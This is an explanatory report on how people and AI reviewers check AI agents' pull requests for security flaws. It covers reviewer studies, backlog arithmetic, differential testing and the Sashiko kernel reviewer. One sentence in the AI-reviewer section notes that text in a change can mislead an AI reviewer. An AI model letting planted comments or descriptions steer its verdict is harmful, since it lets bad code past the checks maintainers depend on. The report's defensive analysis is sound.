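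The pull request also draws her attention away from the deleted `commonpath` check. It describes a server crash caused by a relative path, so she would naturally verify that the crash is fixed, and it is. She would have to work out separately what the deleted check used to reject, which no comment or test documents.

A reviewer who has seen this mistake before would probably spot it at once, as most participants did with SQL injection. That is a good reason to send changes in `paths.py` to a security team. A general warning to look for vulnerabilities might help less, since only 7 of the 52 people who received one found the unchecked number.

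### Telling reviewers that a machine wrote the code

Some kernel maintainers wanted AI labels so they could review labelled patches differently. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested how such labels affect reviewers' attention. They tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, who each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. Comments in the code attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool and showed the supposed prompt. People had written all the code, and each passage was labelled for some participants but not others, so differences in code quality couldn't explain the result.

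Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex passages, but they didn't read it more thoroughly, judging by how far their eyes jumped between points. In interviews, 20 of the 32 said they had applied the same criteria to both kinds of code, and 14 said they had used the prompt, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. The researchers planted faults in the code but didn't measure who found them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra time was useful.

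A label can also make reviewers too trusting. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci studied how people judge security patches from automated repair tools. According to their pre-published plan, *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (2022), master's students rated each patch as correct, partially correct or wrong. When the researchers revealed which patches came from a security tool, significantly more students switched to those patches, whether or not they were correct. An agent's pull request titled "Fix security vulnerability" might have a similar effect, though the experiment used older tools and took place in a classroom.

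Security also depends more on review than it used to. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers who used AI assistants, found that they tended not to consider security until they reviewed the code. Developers used to consider it while writing the code. If the reviewer then reads for structure and style, nobody may have considered security.

### Agents' pull requests in real projects

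Most research on how people review agents' work outside the laboratory uses AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests from GitHub. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that it contains 932,791 agent pull requests and 6,618 human ones. Many studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks).

Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, found 1,293 security-related pull requests in that subset. Maintainers merged 61.5% of those they had decided on, compared with 77.3% of the others. Security-related pull requests took a median of 3.9 hours to review and received an average of 2.5 review comments, compared with less than seven minutes and 1.0 comments for the others. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that people review agents' security work more cautiously.

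The breakdown by agent makes that less clear:

| Agent | Merged, security-related | Merged, other | Median hours, security-related | Median hours, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 86.6% | 85.8% | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Cursor | 76.5% | 74.5% | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Claude Code | 58.6% | 73.6% | 5.13 | 1.71 |
| Devin | 52.1% | 55.8% | 23.76 | 7.68 |
| GitHub Copilot | 49.6% | 55.5% | 18.32 | 12.87 |

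Overall, the merge rate is 16 percentage points higher for ordinary pull requests than for security-related ones, but the difference is 6 points or less for every agent except Claude Code, and for two agents the security-related ones are merged more often. Much of the overall gap arises because Codex, which has the highest merge rate for both kinds, wrote about two-thirds of the ordinary pull requests but only about a fifth of the security-related ones. The difference in review time is better evidence of caution because it appears for all five agents, though for Codex it is about three minutes.

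Review time is a poor measure of reading time because a pull request can wait a day before someone reads it for two minutes. Half of Codex's ordinary pull requests took about a minute or less, which is too short to review anything substantial. Their developers had probably read the code in Codex before opening the pull request, or never read it. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that AIDev can't separate agents that worked autonomously from those that a person called on.

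None of these figures shows whether reviewers rejected the right patches. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, come closer to that question. They selected 675 security-related pull requests from AIDev by a stricter method and ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns, on each project before and after the change. In 104 cases the change added at least one new warning. Their breakdown by outcome works out as follows:

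| Outcome | Pull requests | With a new warning |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 (14%) |
| Rejected | 219 | 29 (13%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (24%) |

Merged patches were about as likely as rejected ones to have a new warning, so reviewers' decisions did little to filter out what Semgrep could detect. Among merged patches from Copilot, Devin and Codex, the most frequent warning was path traversal, in which a request reaches files outside the permitted directory, as in the path-check patch.

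Nobody confirmed that each warning was a real vulnerability, and Semgrep misses many flaws a person might see. A reviewer may also have had the contributor fix other problems before merging, and this comparison can't include those fixes.

### Does anyone look, and do they keep looking?

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no human comment on 1,249 of 11,048 (11%) closed agent pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars. That count includes both merged and rejected pull requests, and a person can read a patch carefully and approve it without commenting.

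*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked only merged pull requests, from a different collection, over time. In mid-2025, more than half of agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. Developers seem to have become less willing to merge agents' code without review.

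Much of this review isn't independent. In 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's pull request was the developer who had assigned the agent the work, compared with a corresponding 21.5% for human-written pull requests. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if she counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues say that which reading is correct can't be determined from the data. For security, counting her as the author seems more useful, because a developer who asked for a crash fix already believes that the crash is the problem.

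In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked whether reviewers grow careless with practice. They studied 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient with everyone.

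Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains this. They argue that a reviewer who had merely learned to trust an agent would approve more often but inspect the code just as closely. But better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on, and all four agents they compared received updates during the period. The researchers had no measure of code quality, so they can't rule out improved code as an explanation. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), confirmed the rise in approvals but not its own prediction that reviewers' comments would come to show less effort.

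Both trends can be real. Projects may have begun reviewing more of their agents' pull requests while individual reviewers approved a larger share of what they saw. To find out whether the approvals became less reliable, someone would have to count the flaws later found in approved patches.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose *P* patches arrive each day, a review takes *m* minutes, and *R* reviewers can each spend *t* minutes a day on reviews. The number of unreviewed patches then changes each day by

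```
P - (R × t) / m
```

If the file server has four reviewers who can each spare an hour a day, and a review takes 20 minutes, they can handle 4 × 60 / 20 = 12 patches a day. They can keep up with ten new patches a day. If contributors start using agents and the number rises to 20, the backlog grows by eight patches a day and reaches 240 after 30 days.

To keep up, the project would need seven reviewers instead of four, or the four would have to cut each review from 20 minutes to 12. Requiring two people to read every patch would halve the project's capacity to six patches a day, which is fewer than it received before anyone used an agent.

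Patches also differ greatly in size. An agent can write a 1,500-line patch from a one-sentence prompt. Khojah and colleagues allowed up to ten minutes for a self-contained file of about 77 lines. That limit is not a measured reading speed, but at the same pace the 1,500-line patch would take more than three hours, most of the four reviewers' combined review time for a day.

Before agents, the effort of writing a patch limited how many arrived. It was also evidence about the contributor, because someone who had learned the project's code and rules was likely to answer questions and fix mistakes.

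### Apache DataFusion in autumn 2026

The same arithmetic applies to a real project, Apache DataFusion, an open-source database query engine. Lamb (2026), one of its maintainers, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. If the rise took 50 days, the maintainers fell behind by only four pull requests a day. The number of people opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October.

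One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Several accounts sent pull requests to more than 20 projects within 30 days, and some submitted over 500 in all. Lamb doubts that anyone paid much attention to that many changes, and infers that most of the new pull requests came from short prompts with little or no human review. Lamb often got what looked like unedited AI replies within minutes of commenting.

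The flood also delayed other work. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, written in October, Lamb (2026) says that established contributors often waited weeks for a review and that larger projects made less progress than they should have.

DataFusion changed its rules during the autumn:

- Contributors without write access may have only three pull requests open at a time, not counting drafts.
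- The project's AI policy tells agents to open a pull request only with meaningful human oversight, and maintainers close those without it sooner.
- A script labels accounts that submit unusually many pull requests. Maintainers close these when the author ignores comments or pastes in an agent's answers.
- Tests on a contributor's patch now run in the contributor's own copy of the project and use that person's allowance of computing time.

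The last change cut the wait for tests to start from more than seven hours on some days to minutes. The backlog still grew. On 1 December, Lamb wrote that the number of open pull requests was still climbing and that this was unlikely to change. A limit of three open pull requests per person restrains a prolific account, but it can't cap the total while new accounts keep arriving.

Lamb has also begun asking for changes far more often, even on pull requests that someone else has already approved, because maintainers increasingly seem to approve patches solely on an agent's recommendation. In one case, Lamb asked the author to read the code comments and rewrite them in their own words, and the patch shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another patch went from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191. At the pace of the eye-tracking experiment, this would cut the reading time from more than two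 and a half hours to about 25 minutes.

Some problems don't show up in any single patch. Different authors sent DataFusion small fixes for subqueries (queries inside other queries), each of which added a special case and led to further bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers eventually stopped accepting these fixes and started on a proper design. A reviewer who judged each patch by whether it fixed the reported query could reasonably have approved them all.

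### Choosing whose patches to read

Lamb now prioritizes pull requests that another contributor has already approved, and those from users of the software, previous contributors, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with some history elsewhere. An earlier approval suggests that someone has helped improve the patch. The sender's identity is weak evidence about the code, because a trusted contributor's agent can write `startswith` as easily as a stranger's can.

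GitHub lets a project temporarily restrict activity to people who have contributed before, or allow only its collaborators to open pull requests. Either setting would shorten the queue faster than DataFusion's limit does, but would also turn away newcomers with useful fixes.

Plenty of AI-assisted work is good. Torvalds, for example, credited AI with driving many of the fixes in a November test release of Linux. A higher share of good patches makes reviewing more worthwhile, but it doesn't shorten the queue, because reviewers have to read a correct patch about as closely as a subtly wrong one to tell them apart.

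Agarwal and colleagues also analysed 3,100 articles and online discussions about code review and concluded that AI can improve or damage a project's software, depending on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises reviews. DataFusion is short of people with that expertise, and it used to find some of them among new contributors. Lamb used to put newcomers first, partly as an investment in the community. He concedes that the new priorities make it harder for newcomers to build the track record they now need.

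## Comparing a program's behaviour before and after a patch

A reviewer can miss the flaw in the path-check patch, but a tool can run the old and new versions on thousands of paths and list every path for which the results differ. Someone still has to decide which of those differences are mistakes.

### Two conditions for a safe patch

Let P be the old program and P' the patched one. B is the set of inputs that trigger the bug in P, and I is the set of other inputs whose handling the developer meant to change. The patch is safe if it meets two conditions:

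```
for every input x in B:               P'(x) is safe
for every input x outside B and I:    P'(x) = P(x)
```

For the path check, B contains relative paths such as `report.txt`, which crash the old server, and I is empty. The agent's patch meets the first condition because it rejects every relative path. It violates the second condition because P rejects `/srv/data-old/keys` and P' accepts it.

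A patch needs to make a program secure and keep it useful. Sarker, Satter and Bultan (2026) point out in *Quantitative Symbolic Patch Impact Analysis* that a program that halts on every input is perfectly secure but useless.

The second condition uses the old program as the specification for every input it handled properly. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) recommends this because the old program is always available, whereas nobody has a known-correct patch to compare with while a new one is under review. The other two sets are harder to determine, because a bug report usually gives one or two members of B, and developers rarely write down I.

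### What passing tests leave open

A test suite runs the program on a finite list of inputs. If every test passes, P' gave the expected results on those inputs, but the tests provide no direct evidence about others. This is why the file server's tests can't distinguish the agent's patch from a correct one.

AI-written patches often fail in cases the existing tests don't cover. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran three AI repair systems on 209 vulnerabilities they had collected from 20 projects. They first accepted every patch that stopped the original exploit and passed the existing tests. More than 40% of the accepted patches then failed the new tests that the projects' developers had written alongside their own fixes.

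Some of these failures left no security hole. In one case, the PHP call `range(9.9, '0')` crashed the interpreter. The developers' patch made it return ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9, as they intended. The AI's patch also stopped the crash, but it made the call report an error instead.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found a similar gap for ordinary bugs. It examined 877 AI-written patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), 68 of them failed when the researchers ran all the developers' tests. Newly generated tests then showed that 260 patches behaved differently from the developers' own fixes, and 215 of those had passed all the developers' tests.

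Several methods look beyond the existing tests:

| Method | What it needs | What it reports | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-aware static analysis | The source of both versions and a set of rules | Warnings that only the new version triggers | Sorting real warnings from false ones |
| Exploit replay with regression tests | The original exploit, the tests and a working build | Whether the exploit still works and the tests pass | One build and one test run |
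| Fuzzing the changed code | A build and a harness that feeds it inputs | Inputs that crash the new version | Minutes to days of computing |
| Differential fuzzing | Builds of both versions and a choice of outputs to compare | Inputs on which the versions disagree | Two runs per input, and a person to judge the differences |
| Symbolic comparison | Code that a tool can translate into formulas | The conditions under which the versions disagree, or a proof that they never do | Computing time that rises steeply with the size of the code |

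### Warnings that only the new version triggers

A static analyser searches source code for dangerous patterns without running it. Large projects often have hundreds of old warnings, so on a pull request the analyser usually reports only the new ones. Semgrep scans the modified files, then scans the earlier versions of those that produced warnings, and drops every warning that appears in both. These scans are quick, but according to Semgrep's glossary they can't follow data from one file to another.

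GitHub filters more strictly, showing an alert in a pull request only if the diff contains every line the alert identifies, according to *Code scanning alerts*. GitHub narrowed the display in 2023 because developers had been seeing alerts unrelated to their changes, according to *Code scanning shows more accurate and relevant alerts on pull requests*. But if a patch deleted a check in one file and thereby made an unchanged `open` call in another file dangerous, the alert would point to the unchanged call, so a reviewer would have to look for it on the repository's Security tab. GitLab's design document for its own diff-based scanner also warns of missed vulnerabilities.

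The analyser may not flag the `startswith` line, even though it is in the diff. Both versions check the path before opening the file, so a rule that looks for a missing check finds nothing new. The analyser would need a rule that flags directory names compared as plain text.

Static analysers miss many flaws even without a filter. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), people judged 39% of a set of AI-generated code samples vulnerable. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, flagged 34% of the vulnerable samples, and Semgrep flagged 54%. About a third of CodeQL's flags and nearly half of Semgrep's were wrong.

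In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) tested the analysers CodeQL, Semgrep and Infer on 20,000 vulnerable and fixed versions of C and C++ code. They counted the warnings in the files that each fix changed. When they compared a random vulnerable version with a random fixed one, the vulnerable one had more warnings 49.5% to 52.6% of the time (counting ties as half), which is about what chance would give.

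This measure underrates diff-aware scans. One new warning on top of a hundred old ones hardly changes the count, but a diff-aware scan would show it by itself. More worryingly, 79% of the Semgrep runs had parsing errors or timeouts, yet all of them reported success. A lack of new warnings therefore doesn't prove that all the code was analysed. Running time can also be a problem, since two CodeQL queries could use up a 12-hour limit.

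A flaw can also build up over several harmless-looking changes. *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (Majumdar, 2026) collects 15 such vulnerabilities in Python projects. Semgrep and another analyser, Bandit, gave a relevant warning on one of the responsible commits in only 2 cases, and in 4 when they scanned the complete code. Neither kind of scan caught any of the three path-traversal flaws. Majumdar selected cases in which each commit looked harmless, so detection rates for ordinary flaws should be higher.

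### Replaying the exploit

The most direct way to check the first condition is to run the original exploit against the patched program. A careful replay, as in *The History Is the Detector* (2026), confirms that the exploit works on the old version, fails on the new one, and works again after someone reverts the patch. The last step guards against mistaking an unrelated failure, such as a broken test setup, for a successful patch.

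The "exploit" for the path check is a request for `report.txt`. It crashes the old server but not the new one, so the agent's patch passes.

*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes an incomplete security fix in plexus-utils, a Java library used throughout the Maven build system. A malicious archive could contain an entry named `../escape.txt`, which the library wrote outside the folder where the user was unpacking the archive. In 2016 the project added a `startsWith` check that the entry's full path began with the folder's path. This blocked `../escape.txt`, but if the folder was called `target`, an entry named `../target_EVIL/f` still passed the check and was written outside the folder. The project corrected this in 2025 by comparing against the folder's path plus a separator.

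Comparing the library before and after the 2016 fix would not have revealed the gap, because the old version had no check and both versions accept `../target_EVIL/f`. That input belongs to B, so the fix fails the first condition. In the file server, the old check was correct, so the same line of code fails the second condition, and a comparison does reveal it. Testing a security patch therefore requires both new attacks, to find vulnerabilities the patch failed to fix, and a comparison with the old version, to find any it introduced.

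P2Patch generates new attacks using two AI agents. One writes an exploit, the other patches the program, and the first then attacks the patched version. Each exploit that works becomes a permanent test for later patches. Across 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects, the attacker found a different working exploit in 41% of runs after the patch had blocked the first one. The final patches blocked 84.7% of a separate set of attacks that neither agent had seen, compared with 78.1% for patches that Claude Code wrote in a single attempt. The attacker may stop finding exploits only because it has run out of budget.

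### Fuzzing the changed code

A fuzzer generates large numbers of inputs, keeps and varies those that reach new parts of the program, and reports any that cause a crash. New code is a good place to concentrate fuzzing. *Raise or Check?* (2026) cites a finding that 77% of 23,000 bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, were regressions from recent changes.

CIFuzz, OSS-Fuzz's tool for pull requests, builds each commit and typically fuzzes it for 10 minutes, according to *Not In My Git Yard* (2026). Developers have to write a harness, a small program that passes the generated inputs to the code, and the fuzzer can reach only what the harness exposes. *PR-Aware Automated Unit Test Generation* (2026) describes WAFLGo, a fuzzer that steers its inputs towards recently changed code and code that depends on the same data.

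Even fuzzers aimed at a patch often fail to reach it. *G-Fuzz* (2024) chose 50 patched locations in gVisor, a program that isolates other programs from the operating system. Three fuzzers each had 20 runs of 24 hours, and 28 of the locations were not reached by any of them. A 10-minute run that finds no crash is weak evidence if the fuzzer never executed the changed line.

Ordinary fuzzing would also make the agent's version of the path check look better, because the old version crashes on relative paths and the new one never crashes. The fuzzer would not report that the new version accepts `/srv/data-old/keys`, because the check returns normally.

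### Running both versions on the same paths

Differential fuzzing removes that blind spot by running both versions on each input and comparing the results. For the path check, a few lines of Python are enough:

```python
import os

base = "/srv/data"

def old(path):
    return os.path.commonpath([base, path]) == base

def new(path):
    return path.startswith(base)

def compare(paths):
    for path in paths:
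        try:
            before = old(path)
        except ValueError:       # the old version crashed
            continue
        after = new(path)
        if after != before:
            print(path, before, after)
```

The function skips paths that crash the old version, because the old behaviour is no guide there. Given the four paths from the first section's table, it prints one line:

```
/srv/data-old/keys False True
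```

The safe repair, which refuses relative paths and otherwise keeps `commonpath`, would produce no output for any list of paths.

The hard part is generating a path that exposes the difference. If each random path does so with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* paths does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.0001, 10,000 paths give a chance of about 63%, and reaching 95% takes about 30,000.

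Even *p* = 0.0001 requires a generator that builds paths from plausible directory names. If the generator chose each character at random from 40 possibilities, only about one path in 260 trillion (40^9) would start with the nine characters of `/srv/data`.

It is much better to start from `base` and make small edits: add a character, remove one, add a slash and a file name, or double a slash. If one path in ten adds an ordinary character directly after `/srv/data`, the odds change completely:

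| How the generator builds paths | Chance per path | Paths tried | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 1 in 260 trillion | 10,000 | Practically zero |
| Random combinations of directory names | 1 in 10,000 (assumed) | 10,000 | 63% |
| Small edits to `base` | 1 in 10 (assumed) | 50 | More than 99% |

The small edits also turn up a second difference:

```
//srv/data/report.txt True False
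```

Python's `normpath` function keeps a doubled slash at the start of a path, so the doubled slash can remain after the server's earlier clean-up step. The old version ignores the extra slash and accepts the path, while the new one rejects it. This change might break an old client that sends such paths, but it exposes nothing.

Sarker and Lahiri measured how well differential testing works on security patches. They used 118 memory-safety vulnerabilities from 40 C and C++ projects, with 134 correct patches and 251 wrong ones. All the patches stopped the original crash. The tool ran the old and new versions on inputs that didn't crash the old one, and compared the values that the changed function wrote to memory. Results depended heavily on where the inputs came from:

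| Source of the inputs | Wrong patches flagged | Correct patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical changes to the crashing input | 10% | 6% |
| An AI model given the code and the crash report | 46% | 16% |
| An AI model asked first to predict how this patch might change behaviour | 64% | 18% |
| The same inputs, pooled and run on every patch | 71% | 30% |

Most of the detections came from comparing the two versions of the program. With the inputs in the third row, this comparison caught 64% of the wrong patches, while a check for only new crashes and failed builds caught 6%. The AI model's predictions, without running any code, flagged 79% of the wrong patches and 19% of the correct ones.

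The researchers made the wrong patches by altering correct ones, for example by reversing a condition, and an agent's mistakes may be subtler. Wrong patches also made up 65% of the collection. If only 10 of a project's 100 patches were wrong, then at the rates in the third row the tool would flag about 6 of those 10 and 16 of the 90 correct ones, so most flags would be false alarms. However, each flag comes with an input that shows the change in behaviour, which is quicker to judge than a bare warning.

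### Comparing all inputs at once

Symbolic execution can cover inputs that nobody thought to generate. It runs a program with symbols in place of actual values and records the condition for taking each route through the code, along with the result. This turns each version into a logical formula. A program called a solver then searches for an input on which the two formulas give different results. If the solver proves that none exists, the versions agree on every input that the formulas cover.

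For the path check, a solver that handles text could describe the dangerous difference exactly: the new version wrongly accepts any path that begins with `/srv/data` and whose next character isn't a slash.

Sarker and colleagues also calculated the share of inputs that a patch affects. One Linux patch changed the result only for values from 8 to 63, which is 56 of 2^32 possible inputs. A test of 10,000 random inputs would have about a 1 in 7,700 chance of including any of those 56. Another Linux patch, for the same general class of flaw, affected 87.5% of inputs.

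In a test set of deliberately good and bad patches, the bad ones affected 96.65% of inputs on average and the good ones 29.03%. The bad patches were crude, such as replacing the input with a fixed safe value, so affecting a large share of inputs is a useful sign of that kind of repair. A small share is a poor guide to safety. The agent's `startswith` patch changes the result for only a tiny fraction of all possible paths, but an attacker can choose which path to supply.

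The drawback is scale. The researchers tested programs of 8 to 64 lines that they had cut out of larger projects. One search method halves the range of every input at once, so two inputs give four regions to check and five give 32, and each region may need dividing again. A faster method handles one input at a time. It measured the unaffected share more closely on 21 of 42 programs with several inputs, and the slower method did so on 13, but the faster one can miss conditions that involve several inputs together. Symbolic comparison suits a short, critical function like the path check better than a whole server.

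### Which differences are mistakes?

None of these tools can determine from the two versions alone whether a difference is a mistake. The comparison function prints `/srv/data-old/keys` and `//srv/data/report.txt` in the same format. A person who knows what the server is for can see that the first is a security hole and the second is a minor nuisance, or possibly an improvement.

The simplest case is refactoring, where a developer reorganises code without meaning to change its behaviour. Both B and I are then empty, so every difference in behaviour is a mistake. *DIFUZZI* (2026) reports that differential fuzzing of AI-refactored code found differences that the existing tests had missed.

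Security fixes are harder because developers often change more than the crash requires. Sarker and Lahiri give an example from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The old code released a file record when a function returned 0, which meant success, and then tried to use the record. The fix released the record only when the function returned a negative value, which signals an error. It also made the program stop on those errors, where the old version had carried on without crashing. The tool flags this correct fix because it changes what happens on inputs that never triggered the bug. The researchers attributed only 29% of the tool's false alarms to limitations of the comparison.

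People can't always tell whether a patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix is wrong. In the SWE-bench study, the researchers examined 77 such patches. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and were uncertain about 51, presumably because the bug reports lacked enough detail about what the program should do.

One way to find out whether a change in behaviour was intended is to ask the engineer who made it. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes tests for risky code changes before they merge, looking for tests that pass on the old version and fail on the new one. Over about six weeks, the team sent 41 engineers a short message asking whether they had intended the change in behaviour. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. About four in five messages didn't lead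 to a confirmed bug, but engineers said dismissing one took only a few minutes.

This may work less well when an agent wrote the patch. The developer who requested it may never have thought about sibling directories, and would have to work out the answer from the server's purpose.

Another solution is to infer the intention from the pull request. *Testora* (2025) generates tests, runs them on both versions, and asks a language model whether the title, description and commit messages explain each difference. In one project, a pull request described as only adding support for a new array interface also changed the results of some entropy calculations, and the developers merged it without noticing the change. *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (2026) has the model first write down what should change and what should stay the same, and then generates tests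 for both.

The path-check pull request is described as a fix for a crash on relative paths, but both differences involve absolute paths, so a reviewer has reason to question them. A vaguer title, such as "Simplify path validation", would help less, and an attacker could describe the harmful change as intended.

Once someone decides that the server must refuse `/srv/data-old/keys`, the project can record that rule as a test. The test will fail if another agent replaces `commonpath` with `startswith`.

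## AI systems as reviewers of code changes

A project with too few people to review its patches can also have an AI model review them. Each review costs cents, but it helps only if the model catches flaws that the human reviewers miss.

### What the reviewer receives and returns

An AI reviewer is a model inside a program that supplies it with the diff, a description of the change, and usually the rest of the repository. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) used a typical arrangement, giving Claude models a bug report and a copy of the project with the patch applied. The model could read any file, run commands, and write and run its own tests. It returned a pass or fail verdict and a list of findings. With those tools, the model could test the path check on `/srv/data-old/keys`, if it thought of trying such a path. Text in a change can mislead an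 AI reviewer, because the model reads comments and descriptions along with the code.

Each project decides what effect an AI reviewer's verdict can have. Some AI reviewers only comment. Trust My Bot, an agent tool whose developers co-wrote the Shen study, has an AI review every push and uses the verdict as a gate.

### Sashiko

The best-documented AI reviewer is Sashiko, which reads patches to the Linux kernel. A Google team built it, according to Gushchin and Brewer (2026) in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, although Posch credited the kernel's AI reviews to Meta in a headline. The project belongs to the Linux Foundation, and the kernel developer Chris Mason wrote the first version of its prompts. According to the Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko*, the public service reviews everything sent to the main kernel mailing list, and Google pays for the computing.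 Meta's contribution seems to be money and model access for a scheme that Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, announced in August. The scheme runs several models on each patch to filter out invented findings.

The Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5* lists Sashiko's 11 stages. Each of the first seven examines the patch from one angle, such as memory handling, locking or security. The next three merge duplicates, discard concerns that the code contradicts, and estimate severity. The last stage writes an email with comments beside the relevant lines. The path-check flaw would fall under the second stage, which compares the code with the commit message and looks for side effects the message doesn't mention.

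To measure detection, the project used the latest 1,000 kernel commits labelled as fixing an earlier bug. Sashiko, running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 53.6% of those bugs, which were of all kinds, not only security flaws. A second run on the same patch may find different bugs.

The Linux Foundation suggests that this is "in some sense" already better than human review, because people had missed all 1,000 bugs. The comparison is unfair to people because the test leaves out every bug that human reviewers caught, so they score zero by construction.

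### How many of its reports are right?

Published figures for Sashiko's accuracy range from about 9% to more than 80%, mainly because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| "Well within" 20% | False alarms, from limited manual checks | Sashiko's developers |
| About 60% | Reviews that found a real bug | Andrew Morton, memory-management maintainer |
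| 16 of 48 | Email threads with an incorrect review | An evaluation that Wu and colleagues cite |
| 9.3% | Emailed reviews that a maintainer confirmed | Wu and colleagues |

Morton cited his figure in March 2026, when he argued for making Sashiko part of the review process. Lorenzo Stoakes replied that the figure was a rate per review, not per comment (Exelbierd, 2026, *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*). The difference can be large. Suppose ten reviews contain five comments each, and six of the reviews each identify one real bug. The hit rate is 60% per review, but only 6 of the 50 comments (12%) are right, and a developer has to check all 50.

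The lowest figure comes from *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which sampled a month of Sashiko's emails and found that maintainers had replied to 21.2% and confirmed a bug in 9.3%. An unanswered email may still describe a real bug. Maintainers replied to even fewer reports (19.5%) from Syzbot, an automated system that reports crashes it has triggered.

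Wu and colleagues then tried to reproduce the bugs Sashiko had reported. Their system uses one agent to write a program that triggers the bug and another to build a suitable kernel to run it on. For 49 of 100 recent reports, it produced a crash that matched Sashiko's description, at an average cost of 21 cents per report attempted. They sent these 49 programs to the maintainers, who replied to 35 and confirmed 34.

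The paper compares that 69.4% confirmation rate with Sashiko's 9.3%. The comparison favors the new system because the researchers sent only reports they had already reproduced. Dividing the 34 confirmed bugs by all 100 reports gives 34%, which is still more than three times Sashiko's rate. Many of the reports that maintainers leave unanswered are therefore probably correct. One patch with a memory error that Sashiko had reported was in the main kernel before anyone had a program to demonstrate the error.

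The other 51 reports remain unsettled. Some may be false alarms, and others may need hardware that the researchers couldn't imitate. The method also depends on a crash, so, like ordinary fuzzing, it couldn't confirm the path-check flaw.

### What the comments cost

Correct comments can also be a burden. Sashiko reads the code around a patch and may report old bugs that the author had nothing to do with. Exelbierd found that most reviews contain no such comments, but those with any often contain several. In April, Roman Gushchin, who works on Sashiko at Google, described a plan to move reports of old bugs out of patch reviews and into a database for maintainers.

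False alarms can introduce bugs as well as waste time. In *False positive identification rate*, LWN reader iabervon (2026) pointed out that developers may "fix" code that was correct. A reviewer that catches half of all bugs would still make the software worse if its false alarms led developers to add twice as many.

In November, Phillip Lougher, who created the SquashFS file system, nearly quit as its kernel maintainer over AI reviews, according to OpenNET's *Мэйнтейнер SquashFS оказался на грани ухода из-за AI-рецензирования патчей* (2026). Lougher had sent 23 patches, and Morton ran Anthropic's Claude Fable over them. The model found a real bug, a crash that occurs when debugging output is on, and Morton described most of its other remarks as optional. But it also flagged a size check that Lougher had added in response to a review by Sashiko. Lougher complained that contradictory reviews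 could keep a developer making changes forever.

Developers also have to send a patch to a public mailing list to get Sashiko's review. Morton agreed that this was awkward, but private reviews would cost Google more and invite abuse.

### Ninety patches that pass their tests

Field data can't show how often a reviewer approves a bad patch, because nobody knows about all the bad patches. Shen and colleagues studied the question with 90 agent-written patches to Django, a Python web framework. All of them passed the project's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. Three Claude models reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers.

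| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort | Cost per review, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 of 55 | 25 of 55 | 2 of 35 | $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 of 55 | 27 of 55 | 3 of 35 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 of 55 | 28 of 55 | 4 of 35 | $0.008 |

Higher effort helped every model, but even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the models is a strong gate. Two of the three researchers work on a product that relies on such a gate, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

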